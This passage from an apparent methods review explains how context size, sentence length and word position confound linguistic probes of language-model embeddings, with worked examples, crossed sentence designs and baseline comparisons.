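| Sign that a word matters | Class decisions change | Probability falls by 18% |

In the Zande sentence, "speak" is enough for a probe to assign a visible word to the class "language". To predict a masked "Zande", a model also needs "Azande" and "Pa-Zande", since every other language fits "speak" just as well. A word that shifts the probability slightly can count as used even if it would never change a probe's decision.

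Lai and colleagues also found that nearby words matter most. BERT used the words right beside the target about 90% of the time, and words more than 20 places away about 65% of the time. Masking the most useful words, about 35% of the context, made the prediction as poor as having no context. These words were 6.3 places from the target on average, compared with 9.4 for all context words.

For a study of length, masking has an advantage over cutting because it changes the amount of information without changing sentence length or the target's position. However, BERT's training masks only about 12% of tokens, so heavily masked input is unusual for it, and the masks themselves may cause part of the damage. In a recurrent model with the same training, about 70% of the context had to be masked before predictions changed as much. This suggests that masks do not necessarily disrupt a model's predictions,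 though BERT may be more sensitive to them.

### A probe may learn the label from neighbouring words

A few words of context may also be enough because the probe learns to recognize a telling neighbour instead of the target's meaning. A word's vector contains a good deal of information about the words next to it.

Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, trained a small network to identify a word's neighbours from the word's own vector in BERT, choosing among 8,282 words. At the best layer for each distance, the network identified the next word 62.3% of the time and the previous word 51.2% of the time. Accuracy fell to 24.2% for words two places away and 14.7% for words three places away. Accuracy was between 6 and 12% from the input vectors, which contain no context. The immediate neighbours were easiest to recover from the second and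 third layers and harder to recover from higher layers.

This led Kunz and Kuhlmann to propose the context-only hypothesis, that a probe uses only the identity of neighbouring words. They argue that the usual baselines cannot rule it out. Random word vectors and input vectors contain no direct information about a word's neighbours, so a probe could beat both by using neighbours alone. A model with random weights mixes in the context, but a trained model may preserve the neighbours' identities better. Simpler probes and smaller training sets did not help rule it out either. With more data, probes for grammatical relations did best on BERT's sixth layer, but with 512 training examples or fewer, they did better on its input vectors than on that layer.

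A probe can partly predict semantic class from word identity alone. When Zhao and colleagues gave every word a random vector and averaged the vectors in each sentence, F1 was still 0.637, compared with 0.835 for BERT's last layer. Random vectors contain no information about meaning, so the probe must have learned which words tend to occur with which class.

The problem is worst when the target word has the same few neighbours throughout the short sentences. Suppose that "slept", "flew" or "hung" follows every animal "bat" in a dataset, and "cracked", "broke" or "split" follows every sporting one. The probe then only has to distinguish six words, which is far easier than distinguishing 8,282, and the same six appear in the test set. Even a perfect score would not show that the vector represents the sense of "bat". In long natural sentences, the cue varies more and is often further from the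 target word. A probe's score can therefore fall from short to long sentences because the probe loses this shortcut, even if the model represents the sense equally well in both.

A simple check is to train a classifier on the identities of the neighbouring words, without a language model, and compare it with the probe at each context size. If the two score the same, the probe's score is no evidence that the embedding encodes anything beyond the neighbouring words. If the probe does better, it may still be relying partly on those words, or generalizing from one neighbour to similar ones.

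Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, used a more direct control in left-to-right models. They compared noun and verb uses of words such as "walk" in six models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. They removed what all uses of a word have in common and the general difference between nouns and verbs, which left a part specific to, say, "walk" as a verb. In the two largest models, a probe using this remainder still distinguished nouns from verbs with 90% and 94% accuracy.

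Houghton and colleagues tested whether the remainder was carried over from the preceding context by fitting a linear map that predicts a word's vector from the vector before it. They fitted the map on words other than those under study. In the last layer, it accounted for only 11 to 21% of the remainder. A quarter of the way through the layers, it accounted for up to 44% in some models, which fits the finding that BERT's lower layers contain the most information about neighbouring words. Since the word itself is the same in both uses, the difference between them must still come from the left context, but most of it is not a simple linear copy of the preceding word's vector.

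### Which side the cue is on

A probe can recover the next word from a BERT vector because BERT attends to words on both sides. In left-to-right models, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as now widely used, the target word's vector cannot reflect cues that come after it. In "We found the bat asleep in the cave", the first four words give no hint of which sense of "bat" is meant, and the cues "asleep" and "cave" come after it.

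| Vector that the probe receives | Words that can affect it in BERT | Words that can affect it in Llama |
|---|---|---|
| bat | All eight | We found the bat |
| asleep | All eight | We found the bat asleep |
| cave | All eight | All eight |

A probe on Llama's vector for "bat" can't reliably identify which sense of the word is meant, because that vector contains no information from later words. The first vector that can combine "bat" with a cue to its sense is the one for "asleep".

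This puts a ceiling on the score. Suppose that two senses are equally common, and that a share p of the sentences has a decisive cue before the target while the rest have none. The best accuracy that a probe on the target can reach is

p + (1 − p)/2

With p = 0.6, Llama can score at most 80%, while BERT could in principle reach 100% if the remaining sentences have their cue on the right. Comparing the two models on such data mostly measures where the cues are.

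Labels cause a related problem, since annotators read the whole sentence. Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, examined how GPT-2 represents the word "bank" in a short story. After mentioning a bank with counters and vaults, the story continues "then a bank of earth holding the river in place". An annotator would label the second "bank" as a river bank. GPT-2's vector for it had strong components related to finance, which is reasonable because the model had processed only the words up to that point. A probe that predicted "finance" here would be marked wrong even though it had decoded the vector correctly.

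Liu and Han also measured how much left context such components need in GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3.5. They took passages in which a component was strong at some token and gave the model only the last 1 to 11 tokens, ending with that one. In the early layers, most components reappeared with the token alone or with very little before it. Later layers had more components that needed a longer stretch, and those that needed the most were often most common in the middle layers. Some did not reappear even with 11 tokens. Much of what current models represent thus also depends on nearby words, but a short window would miss part of what the middle layers represent.

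Cutting the left context also moves the target towards the start of the input. With no left context and no start token, the target becomes the first token, whose vector is abnormal in models such as Qwen. A poor score at context size 0 may then reflect this abnormality more than the missing context. Keeping a neutral prefix of fixed length at every context size avoids this problem.

### Giving a left-to-right model the right context

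Feng and colleagues tested whether extra training can remove the restriction. They used Llama models with 1.3 and 7 billion parameters in which attention had been opened to both sides, with further training on predicting masked words. Some versions then had contrastive training, which moves the vectors of matching texts closer together and those of other texts apart. The probes used last-layer vectors from five-word sentences with the subject in second place and the object in fifth. These are the accuracies, in percent, for predicting whether the subject or object is animate:

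| Model | Object, from 1st word | Object, from 4th word | Subject, from 2nd word | Subject, from 5th word |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BERT base | 94.2 | 94.8 | 100.0 | 94.4 |
| Llama 1.3B, left-to-right | 53.9 | 50.7 | 100.0 | 94.3 |
| Llama 1.3B, two-way | 85.0 | 99.5 | 97.6 | 76.6 |
| Two-way, unsupervised contrastive | 94.4 | 99.6 | 100.0 | 95.7 |
| Two-way, supervised contrastive | 99.3 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.3 |

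Two-way attention made the object's animacy available to earlier words but reduced what later words retained about the subject, from 94.3% to 76.6%. Contrastive training reversed this drop. These figures measure how well information passes between words, not how well a model resolves ambiguity. When Feng and colleagues gave BERT or the ordinary Llama the subject or object noun without its sentence, the noun's vector was still enough for a perfect score.

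The Word-in-Context benchmark is closer to a study of word sense. Using cosine similarity, the 1.3B Llama scored 57.5% in its original form, 51.8% with two-way attention, and 62.9% or 65.0% after the two kinds of contrastive training. The two BERT models scored 61.8% and 67.9%. With 280 test pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about 6 points. The gain from contrastive training is therefore plausible but not firmly established, and the differences from BERT are too small to rank the models.

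The missing right context does not always matter. In predicting human ratings of how strongly a word in its sentence relates to sight, hearing and other senses, the original 7B Llama reached an average correlation of 0.66, compared with 0.67 for BERT base. Giving Llama two-way attention without contrastive training lowered its correlation to 0.47. Conversion therefore produces a different model, whose scores do not describe the word vectors of the original.

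It takes less work to leave the model unchanged and probe a later token. In the ordinary 1.3B Llama, a probe on the last word's vector recovered the subject's animacy in 94.3% of cases, although only two words separated the subject from the last word. When probing for word sense, however, the vector for a later word such as "cave" may suggest an animal whatever the target is. Replacing the target with a neutral word, as in "We found the thing asleep in the cave", tests for this. If the probe still predicts "animal", it is responding to the cue and not to the sense of "bat". The final token's position also equals the sentence's length, so matching lengths matters more with this option.

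Another method is to give the model the same text twice, which Feng and colleagues mention but did not test. The second "bat" can then draw on the whole first copy, including "asleep" and "cave". Sentence length affects position here too, because if a target is at position i in a sentence of n words, its second copy is at position n + i. Two targets that are both fourth in their sentences therefore end up at different positions if the sentences differ in length.

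### Choosing a context size and reporting the curve

Whole sentences are better when a claim is about how a model represents words in ordinary text, or when the property depends on words that are far apart, such as a pronoun and the noun it refers to. The researcher must then control for differences in length and position by choosing or matching the sentences.

Cutting is the better choice for testing how much context a result depends on, or when two datasets differ in sentence length. Keeping exactly k words on each side of the target also puts every target at position k + 1. This requires at least k words on both sides, so the researcher has to drop targets near the start or end of a sentence. A larger k excludes more targets, but a small k leaves fragments that are unlike normal text. With BERT, masking the outer words is a useful second test because it leaves length and position unchanged.

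If the probe uses the target word's own vector from a left-to-right model, only the left context needs to vary. Adding words on the right should not change that vector, apart from rounding error. This is a good test of the code, since any larger change means something is wrong, such as the text being split into different tokens or the model using two-way attention.

The most informative result is a curve of probe scores against context size, for example at 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 words and for the whole sentence. Every point should use the same target occurrences, taken from sentences long enough to supply the extra words. A new probe should be trained at each size, because the scores of a probe trained on whole sentences and tested on fragments would also depend on how well it handles unfamiliar input. For BERT, separate curves for the left and right context show which side the cues are on.

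The score at size 0 shows what can be predicted from the word alone, for instance because one sense is more common, and the rise from there is the contribution of context. Plotting the neighbour-only classifier on the same axes shows how much of that rise the identity of the neighbouring words could explain. There should be a curve for each layer, or at least for a low, a middle and a high one. If the curves cross, the best layer depends on the context size, and a claim about layers holds only for the sizes tested.

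## Choosing sentences: fixed templates, natural text and crossed designs

Once a researcher has chosen a context size, the main ways to obtain sentences are to insert words into a fixed template, select sentences from natural text, or write sentences in which length and word position vary according to a plan.

| Sentences | Length and position | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | The same in every sentence | The result holds for one length and one position |
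| Selected natural text | Vary, but in the same way for every label | Many sentences are unusable, and labels may still differ in other ways |
| Planned variation | Vary independently of the label | The added text has effects of its own |

### Five-word templates

In a fixed template, every sentence has the same length and the target word is always in the same position, so neither length nor position can help a probe predict the label. Klafka and Ettinger (2020), in *Spying on your neighbors*, used this method to measure how much information each word's vector contains about the other words in the sentence. All their sentences had the form of "The lawyer questioned the judge". One probe, for example, was trained to predict from the vector of "questioned" whether the subject was singular or plural.

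The study tested the number, gender and animacy of the nouns and three properties of the verb, including its tense. Each task had 4,000 training and 1,000 test sentences, generated so that both labels were equally common. Every noun and verb was a single token in the models' vocabularies, so positions were the same whether counted in words or tokens. The study trained a separate probe for each of the five positions.

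Even when word position is fixed, other words can reveal the label. The verb "questions", for instance, shows that its subject is singular, so Klafka and Ettinger used only past-tense verbs when they tested grammatical number. They then checked the sentences by training probes on GloVe vectors, which are static embeddings, and these probes scored at chance except on the word that the label described. So when a probe succeeded on the contextual embedding of any other word, the information must have come from the context.

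The first GPT model, which processes text left to right, provided a second check. Probes on its vectors performed at chance for every word before the one whose features they were predicting. From words after the subject, they recovered the subject's number, gender and animacy almost perfectly. BERT's vectors contained number and animacy information throughout the sentence, but probes recovered the subject's gender from other words only about 75% of the time.

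These controls made some sentences unnatural. To vary animacy freely, Klafka and Ettinger had to include sentences such as "The car betrayed the judge".

### Inserting words to increase distance

In five-word sentences, all the words are close together, so proximity alone could explain the high scores. Klafka and Ettinger therefore inserted relative clauses after the subject and adjectives before the object, as in "The lawyer who was hungry found the angry and competent judge". The results hardly changed. The main exception was that ELMo's vector for the object contained clearly less information about the subject's number.

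The insertions change several things at once. In this example, the sentence grows from five words to eleven, the verb moves from third place to sixth, and the object moves from fifth place to eleventh. If the scores stay the same, these changes matter little, unless their effects cancel out. But ELMo's lower score could be due to distance, position, length or the extra clause. The clause may also reveal the answer in the number task, because a plural subject requires "who were hungry".

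*STRUCTURALCOST* (2026), a dataset of human reading times, separates distance from clause structure by comparing relative clauses with prepositional phrases that put the same number of words between subject and verb. A probing study could likewise compare "The lawyer who was hungry found the judge" with "The lawyer from the village found the judge". Both sentences have eight words, with the verb in sixth place, but only the first contains an extra clause. Unlike "was", "from the village" does not reveal the subject's number.

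### Word-sense datasets that hold the frame constant

For word sense, the sentence frame has to stay the same while the target word's meaning changes. Haber and Poesio (2020) wrote their own sentences for ten words with related senses in *Word Sense Distance in Human Similarity Judgements and Contextualised Word Embeddings*. They always made the target word the subject and kept the context as short as possible. For example, "newspaper" is a company in "The newspaper fired its editor in chief" and a physical object in "The newspaper got wet from the rain".

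They chose this design after a preliminary study with ELMo, in which the target's position and grammatical role influenced the vectors so much that they could hide differences in sense. They then fixed both and wrote twelve sentences beginning with "The newspaper", with four amounts of context for each of three senses. The vectors from the six shorter sentences clustered together regardless of sense, and those from the six longer ones were noticeably different. Length or content can therefore affect a vector even when position is fixed. Twelve sentences about one word cannot separate these two effects, because the longer sentences also have more content.

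Haber and Poesio's final sentences still vary somewhat in length. "The newspaper wasn't very interesting" has five words, and "The newspaper lies on the kitchen table" has seven. Trott and Bergen (2021), in *RAW-C*, controlled the frame more tightly for 112 ambiguous words. Each word has four sentences, two for each meaning, and in most cases only one word differs:

- He saw a fruit bat.
- He saw a furry bat.
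- He saw a wooden bat.
- He saw a baseball bat.

Here the target is always the last word of a five-word sentence. The cue to its meaning comes directly before it, so the sentences also work for left-to-right models. Haber and Poesio's sentences don't work for these models, because everything that distinguishes the senses follows the target. When they extended their dataset to 28 nouns in *Patterns of Lexical Ambiguity in Contextualised Language Models* (2021), they had to drop GPT-2 because it gave identical vectors for the target in different contexts.

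RAW-C's verbs have the same problem, as in "broke the promise", where the cue follows the verb. Translating a frame can also move the cue. *Evaluating Contextualized Representations of (Spanish) Ambiguous Words* (2024) describes a Spanish counterpart with 102 nouns, in which the sentences of a pair also differ by one modifier. Most Spanish adjectives follow the noun, so a cue that a left-to-right model processes before the noun in English may come after it in Spanish.

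### Moving the cue or the target within a frame

Because RAW-C's noun cues are always next to the target, a model that only passes on information about the preceding word could seem to resolve ambiguity. Rivière and Trott (*Start Making Sense(s)*, 2025) tested this in two left-to-right Pythia models, with 14 and 410 million parameters. They looked for attention heads, the parallel units of an attention layer, that attended from the target to the cue. Then they inserted "kind of" or "sort of" between the cue and the target, as in "friendly sort of lamb".

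In the small model, two heads in the third layer had looked like good candidates. After the insertion, one of them still attended to the cue, but the other attended mainly to the word right before the target. The original frame could not reveal this difference. In the larger model, several heads still attended to the cue.

Rivière and Trott also moved the cue to the verb, as in "He swung the bat", or to the subject, as in "The pond was drained". The small model used almost entirely different heads for the two kinds of cue, while the larger one had some heads that attended to both. Findings about a small model from a single frame may therefore apply only to that frame. These tests measured attention but not how well the vectors separated the senses, because human ratings existed only for the original sentences.

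Inserting "kind of" also makes the sentence two words longer and moves the target two places to the right. The following pair avoids this:

- He kind of saw a furry bat.
- He saw a furry kind of bat.

Both sentences contain the same seven words and end in "bat", but the cue is one place from the target in the first and three places away in the second. The meaning changes slightly because "kind of" qualifies a different word in the second.

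Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, show how much such constraints can reduce a dataset. Without fixed positions, 156 to 167 pairs of sentences with unrelated meanings passed their checks, depending on the model. Only 66 to 86 passed for another experiment that required the same tokenization and target position, partly because it also had stricter requirements on how much the model's predictions had to differ.

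One of their examples shows that matching the target word's position is not enough. It pairs "I went to the bank for money" with "I went to the bank for fishing". In the left-to-right models they studied, "bank" has the same vector in both sentences because the word that signals its meaning comes later. Their experiment swapped the target's vector between the two sentences, which can have no effect in this pair. Checking that the two vectors differ would exclude such pairs.

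Scott and colleagues also designed a control for position. They compared the distance between two meanings of a word with the distance between two uses of a word in reordered sentences, such as "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". Length and vocabulary stay the same, but "cat" moves from second place to fifth, changes from subject to object, and gains three words of left context. The control therefore shows how far a vector can move without a change in word sense, but it does not measure the effect of position alone.

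### Results that hold for only one position

Within a template dataset, a constant position cannot mislead the probe. For the same reason, the dataset contains no evidence about any other position.

*Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens* (2026) illustrates how much position can matter. A probe's estimates of how concrete a noun is had a correlation of about 0.98 with human ratings when the noun was the last word of the prompt, and about 0.80 when several words followed it. The study concerns information in the last token's vector, so the lower figure partly reflects what is lost between the noun and that token. The researchers used the prompt with the highest correlation for their main experiments, so their results describe the most favourable position.

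The choice between a template and natural text can also change which layers look best. In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) predicted 58 properties of words, such as frequency, concreteness and emotional tone, from vectors in ten models. They obtained each word's vector in three ways: from the word alone, from the template "What is the meaning of the word [word]?", and by averaging over 50 natural sentences. They scored each probe by the share of variation it explained, minus the share explained when the labels were shuffled.

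Adding either kind of context, a template or natural sentences, raised the median score by 0.112, and averaging over natural sentences worked better than using the template. Words on their own gave later and more pronounced peaks across the layers, while both kinds of context gave flatter profiles. The choice of method mattered about as much as the choice of model.

In the five left-to-right models, the template cannot add information about a particular word, because the text before the word never changes. It may still help because it moves the word out of first position, where some models produce abnormal vectors, or because "meaning" affects how the model processes what follows. Averaging a word's vectors over 50 sentences also averages over many sentence lengths and word positions. This works for a property of the word as a whole but not for word sense, because the average for "bat" would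 mix the animal with the sports equipment.

### Selecting natural sentences

Natural text covers many positions and lengths, but these may be related to the label. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) dealt with this problem for whole-sentence vectors in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\*, vector*. One of their tasks was to predict the depth of a sentence's grammatical tree, the number of levels from the root to the lowest branch. Longer sentences usually have deeper trees, so a probe could do well by using length alone.

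Conneau and colleagues took sentences of 5 to 28 words from a collection of books and selected them so that tree depth and length were no longer correlated. These include long sentences with shallow trees, such as one with 22 tokens and a depth of only 5. To check the selection, they trained a linear classifier on length alone. It predicted depth with 18.1% accuracy, compared with 17.9% for always guessing the most common depth. For the tense of the main verb, length alone gave 56.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, so length and tense were still somewhat related.

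The same idea works for word sense. Suppose a researcher has 400 sentences for each of two senses of "bat", the animal and the sports equipment. The animal sentences include 100 short and 300 long ones, and the sports sentences include 300 short and 100 long ones. Guessing "animal" for every long sentence and "sports" for every short one would be right 75% of the time. If the researcher keeps only 100 sentences for each combination of sense and length, length no longer predicts the sense, but half of the data is discarded.

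Giving both senses the same number of sentences in every length band is safer than only removing the correlation between length and sense. If one sense occurs in very short and very long sentences and the other in medium ones, the correlation can be zero even though length still predicts the sense.

For the vectors of single words, the researcher has to match position as well, because two sentences of equal length can have the target word in different places. Sentences of 5 to 28 words allow 396 combinations of length and position, far too many to match exactly in most datasets. Bands such as "one to three words on the left, more than ten on the right" are more practical. Matching also favours unusual sentences. Conneau and colleagues' long, shallow example consists largely of a list and introductory phrases, which is unusual for long sentences.

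### Shuffling words across positions

Researchers who write their own text can break the link between label and position by random assignment, without discarding any data. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) did this with prompts that place 20 objects in 20 boxes, using statements like "the hat is in Box B". They shuffled the objects' positions in the list between prompts, so position did not predict which object appeared there.

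The probes took as input the vector of each box letter from the middle layer of small left-to-right models. One probe predicted the item's place in the list and another predicted which of 82 objects was in the box. Each probe was trained on 20,000 examples from 1,000 prompts and tested on examples from another 1,000 prompts.

In a model with RoPE in every layer, the probes predicted the place in the list with 94.8% accuracy and the object with 99.0%. In a model with RoPE only in layers with short-range attention, accuracy fell to 82.7% for the place but did not fall for the object (99.4%). The vectors contained a great deal of position information, but it could not help the probes predict the object because place and object were unrelated in the data.

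Shuffling does not prevent position from changing the vectors, so a probe may still do better at some positions than at others, and an average over all positions would hide this. The boxes task also fixes the number of items at 20 and puts the object four words before the letter in every prompt.

With little data, random assignment can leave word position unbalanced between senses by chance. If a researcher randomly assigns 100 sentences per sense to an early or a late position, the share of early positions will typically differ by about 7 percentage points between the senses. Assigning exactly 50 sentences of each sense to each position avoids this.

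### A crossed design

Shuffling breaks the link between position and label, but separating the effects of position and length requires varying them independently. Adding text in front of the target increases both together. For example, He, Villavicencio and colleagues (2026), in *MWE-ECL*, tested whether models interpret "Riley spilled the beans" correctly when a scene at the start of a long input determines its meaning. They point out that they cannot separate the effect of input length from that of the scene's distance from the sentence, because adding filler increases both.

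In a crossed design, every amount of left context occurs with every amount of right context. With the target itself, left contexts of 1 or 10 words and right contexts of 4 or 13 words give lengths of 6, 15, 15 and 24 words:

| Version | Sentence | Left | Right | Position | Length |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Core | The **bat** slept in a cave | 1 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Tail | The **bat** slept in a cave, as somebody mentioned to me on the phone today | 1 | 13 | 2 | 15 |
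| Opening | As somebody mentioned to me on the phone today, the **bat** slept in a cave | 10 | 4 | 11 | 15 |
| Both | As somebody mentioned to me on the phone today, the **bat** slept in a cave, unless I have got the story wrong once again | 10 | 13 | 11 | 24 |

Comparing the tail and opening versions isolates position, because they have the same length and contain the same words, but "bat" is second in the tail version and eleventh in the opening version. Comparing core with tail isolates length, since "bat" is second in each. Comparing opening with the "both" version also isolates length, with "bat" eleventh in each. Comparing core with opening isolates neither, since position and length each increase by nine.

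Suppose a probe on BERT scores 90% on the core version, 88% with the tail added, 80% with the opening added and 77% with both. Added length then lowers the score by 2 points when the target is the second word and by 3 points when it is the eleventh. Moving the target from second to eleventh place in a 15-word sentence lowers the score by 8 points.

This position effect has two parts, because moving the target changes how many words it has on each side. Let l be the change in score from adding nine words on the left of the core sentence, and r the change from adding nine words on the right. Then

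opening − tail = l − r

In the example, l is −10 and r is −2, so the difference is −8. If both were −10, the difference would be zero even though each addition was harmful. A study should therefore report the scores for all four versions, not only the difference.

If the probe uses the target's own vector from a left-to-right model, the "core" and "tail" versions give the same result, and so do the "opening" and "both" versions, so one version from each pair is enough.

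With 20 ambiguous words, 2 senses and 5 frames for each version, the design needs

4 × 20 × 2 × 5 = 800 sentences

or 200 per version. At an accuracy of 80%, the margin of error for one version would be about 5 or 6 points if the sentences were independent. They are not, because each word appears ten times per version. To calculate the uncertainty, He and colleagues repeatedly resampled whole expressions together with all their test items. Resampling whole words would be the equivalent here. Comparing versions of the same core sentence also makes the estimated differences more precise.

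The set is small for training. A linear probe on BERT base has 768 weights and can usually fit 640 training sentences perfectly, even if their labels are random. The probe therefore needs strong regularization (a penalty on large weights), and only its scores on unseen sentences are meaningful.

### Where to put the cue

The cue should be on the same side of the target and at the same distance in all versions. In the crossed sentences, "slept" always comes right after "bat". If the cue were in the added text, versions with the same position would differ in more than length.

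For left-to-right models, the cue has to come before the target, which is hard when the left context is a single word. Adding a nine-word opening to RAW-C's "He saw a furry bat" moves the target, "bat", from fifth place to fourteenth but keeps the cue, "furry", next to it.

The commas in the longer versions are usually separate tokens, so "bat" moves ten tokens rather than nine when the opening comes first. The tail and opening versions have one comma each, so their lengths are equal in tokens as well as in words.

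### Why filler is not neutral

Added text is meant to change only length or position, but its words also affect the vectors. The phrase "on the phone today" might suggest news about a match more than a story about animals. A long opening clause also makes the rest of the sentence a main clause that follows a subordinate one. If many sentences contain the same added text, the probe may adapt to its wording.

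He and colleagues measured the effect of content by replacing neutral filler with cues for the wrong interpretation. In DeepSeek V4 Flash, a large commercial model, the cues had a much larger effect on which interpretation the model preferred when it didn't see the opening scene than on its ability to identify the scene. The size of the effect differed between models. Ordinary filler should do less harm because it isn't meant to mislead, but the experiment shows that texts of the same length can have very different effects.

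Researchers can limit the problem by using several fillers, pairing each one equally often with both senses and, where grammar allows, placing it equally often at the start and end of the sentence. For example, "as somebody mentioned to me on the phone today" and "unless I have got the story wrong once again" can each come first or last.

Researchers should also test the sentences without the cue. When He and colleagues removed the scene that settled the meaning, the models' accuracy was between 48.6 and 51.4%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The equivalent test in the crossed design replaces "slept in a cave" with words that fit both senses, such as "was in the house", and keeps everything else the same. If the probe still predicts the intended sense above chance, the filler or the frame reveals the label.

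### Holding out whole frames and words

Each core sentence in the crossed design appears in four versions. If a researcher splits the 800 sentences at random, "The bat slept in a cave" may be in the training set while the same sentence with an added tail is in the test set. The probe can then succeed by recognizing a near copy. To prevent this, all four versions and all other sentences with the same frame must be on the same side of the split.

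*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) reports that when probes for grammaticality were transferred between the datasets of BLiMP, a benchmark of grammatical and ungrammatical sentence pairs, their accuracy was related to how similar the datasets were in sentence length and vocabulary. This was true only when the probe used later parts of the sentence. After the researchers statistically controlled for similarity, probes still generalized within a grammatical phenomenon, so similarity explained only part of the transfer.

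Holding out whole words tests whether the probe has learned something more general than facts about "bat", but it works only if the words share their labels. "Bat", "crane", "mouse" and "seal" can all be either animals or objects, so a probe trained on some of them can be tested on the others. The senses of "bank" do not fit these labels, so "bank" would need a separate probe with its own training data. If each word has its own probe, the researcher can hold out frames but not words, and the 800 sentences provide only 40 per probe.

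To test new words in new frames, the researcher can train on 16 words and 4 frames per sense, which gives 512 sentences, and test on the other 4 words in the remaining frame, which gives 32. The other 256 sentences share either a word or a frame with the training set, so the researcher leaves them out of that round. Repeating this for all 25 combinations of five word groups and five frames tests every sentence once.

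In natural text, holding out target words can still leave clues in the rest of the sentence. Conneau and colleagues kept any main verb in their tense task from appearing in both the training and test sets. A simple classifier that used only the words in each sentence still reached 77.7%, because other verbs in the same sentence usually had the same tense. For word sense, context words such as "cave" and "wings" can likewise remain useful clues when every target in the test set is new.

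## Testing whether a probe relies on length or position

Even in carefully selected sentences, a word's sense may still correlate with its position or with sentence length. The easiest way to find out how much this matters is to compare the probe with a classifier that gets only length and position. Control tasks, length splits, and changes to the text or the vectors take more work, but they are useful for questions that this comparison can't resolve.

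### A baseline given only length and position

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 sentences for each sense of "bat". The word comes second in 90% of the animal sentences and in 30% of the sporting ones:

| Sense | "Bat" is second | "Bat" is elsewhere |
|---|---:|---:|
| Animal | 900 | 100 |
| Sporting | 300 | 700 |

The best rule based on position alone is to predict "animal" when "bat" is second and "sporting" otherwise. It is right for 900 + 700 = 1,600 of the 2,000 sentences, or 80%. A probe with 85% accuracy is therefore only 5 percentage points better than this rule, although 35 points better than guessing.

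The 400 sentences that the rule gets wrong help show whether the probe used position. A probe with 85% accuracy overall gets 1,700 of the 2,000 sentences right. If it ignores position, it should get about 340 of the 400 right. If it gets all the other 1,600 right by following the position rule, it can get only 100 of the 400 right. Accuracy on these 400 sentences should be calculated separately for each sense, because a probe that always predicts "sporting" would get 300 of them right.

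The baseline should use the same training and test sentences as the probe and count positions in tokens. A linear baseline that gets position as a single number can't separate the second position from both the first and the third, so it is better to treat each position as a category or use a decision tree.

A more flexible classifier does not always get more out of length than a simple one. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, trained a probe on the vector of a prompt's last token to predict whether the code Qwen3-4B was about to write would pass its tests. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.881. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen passing case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failing one, so guessing gives 0.5. A simple classifier given only the prompt's length reached 0.657, and three more flexible ones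 given the same input reached between 0.642 and 0.657.

Length and position are not the only simple features that can predict a label. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, therefore added the words of the prompt to their baseline. They studied whether a model's vectors contain information about the length of the answer it is going to write, so here answer length is the property of interest and prompt length is a possible confound. The main test used Llama 3.1 8B and a set of grade-school maths problems, with 7,473 for training and 1,319 for testing. A linear probe on the prompt's last vector predicted the number of tokens in the answer:

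| Predictor | Average error in tokens |
|---|---:|
| The median length for every answer | 58.7 |
| Prompt length | 52.4 |
| Words in the prompt | 52.0 |
| Prompt length and words | 50.5 |
| Probe | 42.3 |

The probe reduced the error by 16.4 tokens compared with the constant guess, and the prompt's length and words together reduced it by 8.2, so these simple features could account for half of the probe's improvement. No predictor could have reached zero error, because the model's answers to the same prompt vary in length. When Merzouk and colleagues generated ten new answers to each prompt, an answer differed from the median of the other nine by 34.8 tokens on average. The probe closed 69% of the gap between the constant guess's error and this 34.8-token limit.

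In other cases, the probe has almost no advantage over a strong enough baseline. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe predicting whether a model would answer correctly was 2.4 points better than the best baseline built from features of the prompt, but 2.5 points worse on one subset of the questions. Both differences were smaller than the variation between test folds, which was 3.1 to 6.3 points.

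### Control tasks with arbitrary labels

A high score can also come from the probe's own capacity to learn a task, and control tasks measure this capacity. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech label, so that every occurrence of "bat" might count as an adverb, for example. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe has to memorize them word by word. Hewitt and Liang then calculated

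selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They trained several probes on vectors from ELMo's first layer, with these results in percent:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes were about equally good at identifying real parts of speech, but the large network was much better at memorizing arbitrary labels. Its high score on the real task is therefore weaker evidence that the vectors represent grammar. Selectivity can also change the comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% vs. 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points vs. 26.0).

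Control tasks have critics, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents them as a baseline for probes. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table can solve the control task by returning the label each word had in training. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), accuracy on a control task fell substantially when the vectors came from a model with random weights. Control accuracy thus depends on both the probe's capacity and how easily the probe can identify a word from its vector.

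Hewitt and Liang's control task does not test whether a probe uses length or position, because it assigns each word a single random label, regardless of the word's position or the sentence's length. In a study of one ambiguous word, all examples would have the same label.

### Shuffling labels within lengths or positions

Miaschi, Alzetta and colleagues (2021), in *Probing Tasks Under Pressure*, adapted control tasks to test whether probes rely on sentence length. They predicted 77 properties of Italian sentences, such as the depth of the grammatical tree, from BERT's vector for the start token. They used 21,991 sentences of 10 to 30 tokens, with about 1,000 for each length. In one control, they shuffled the values of each property among sentences of the same length, so that the values were still related to length but no longer to anything else in the sentence.

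The probe did far worse on the shuffled values than on the real ones, which suggests that length explains only a small part of its scores for most properties. The gap was smallest for properties of the tree, which depend most on length. For those properties, Miaschi and colleagues suggest that the probe may rely partly on regularities related to length.

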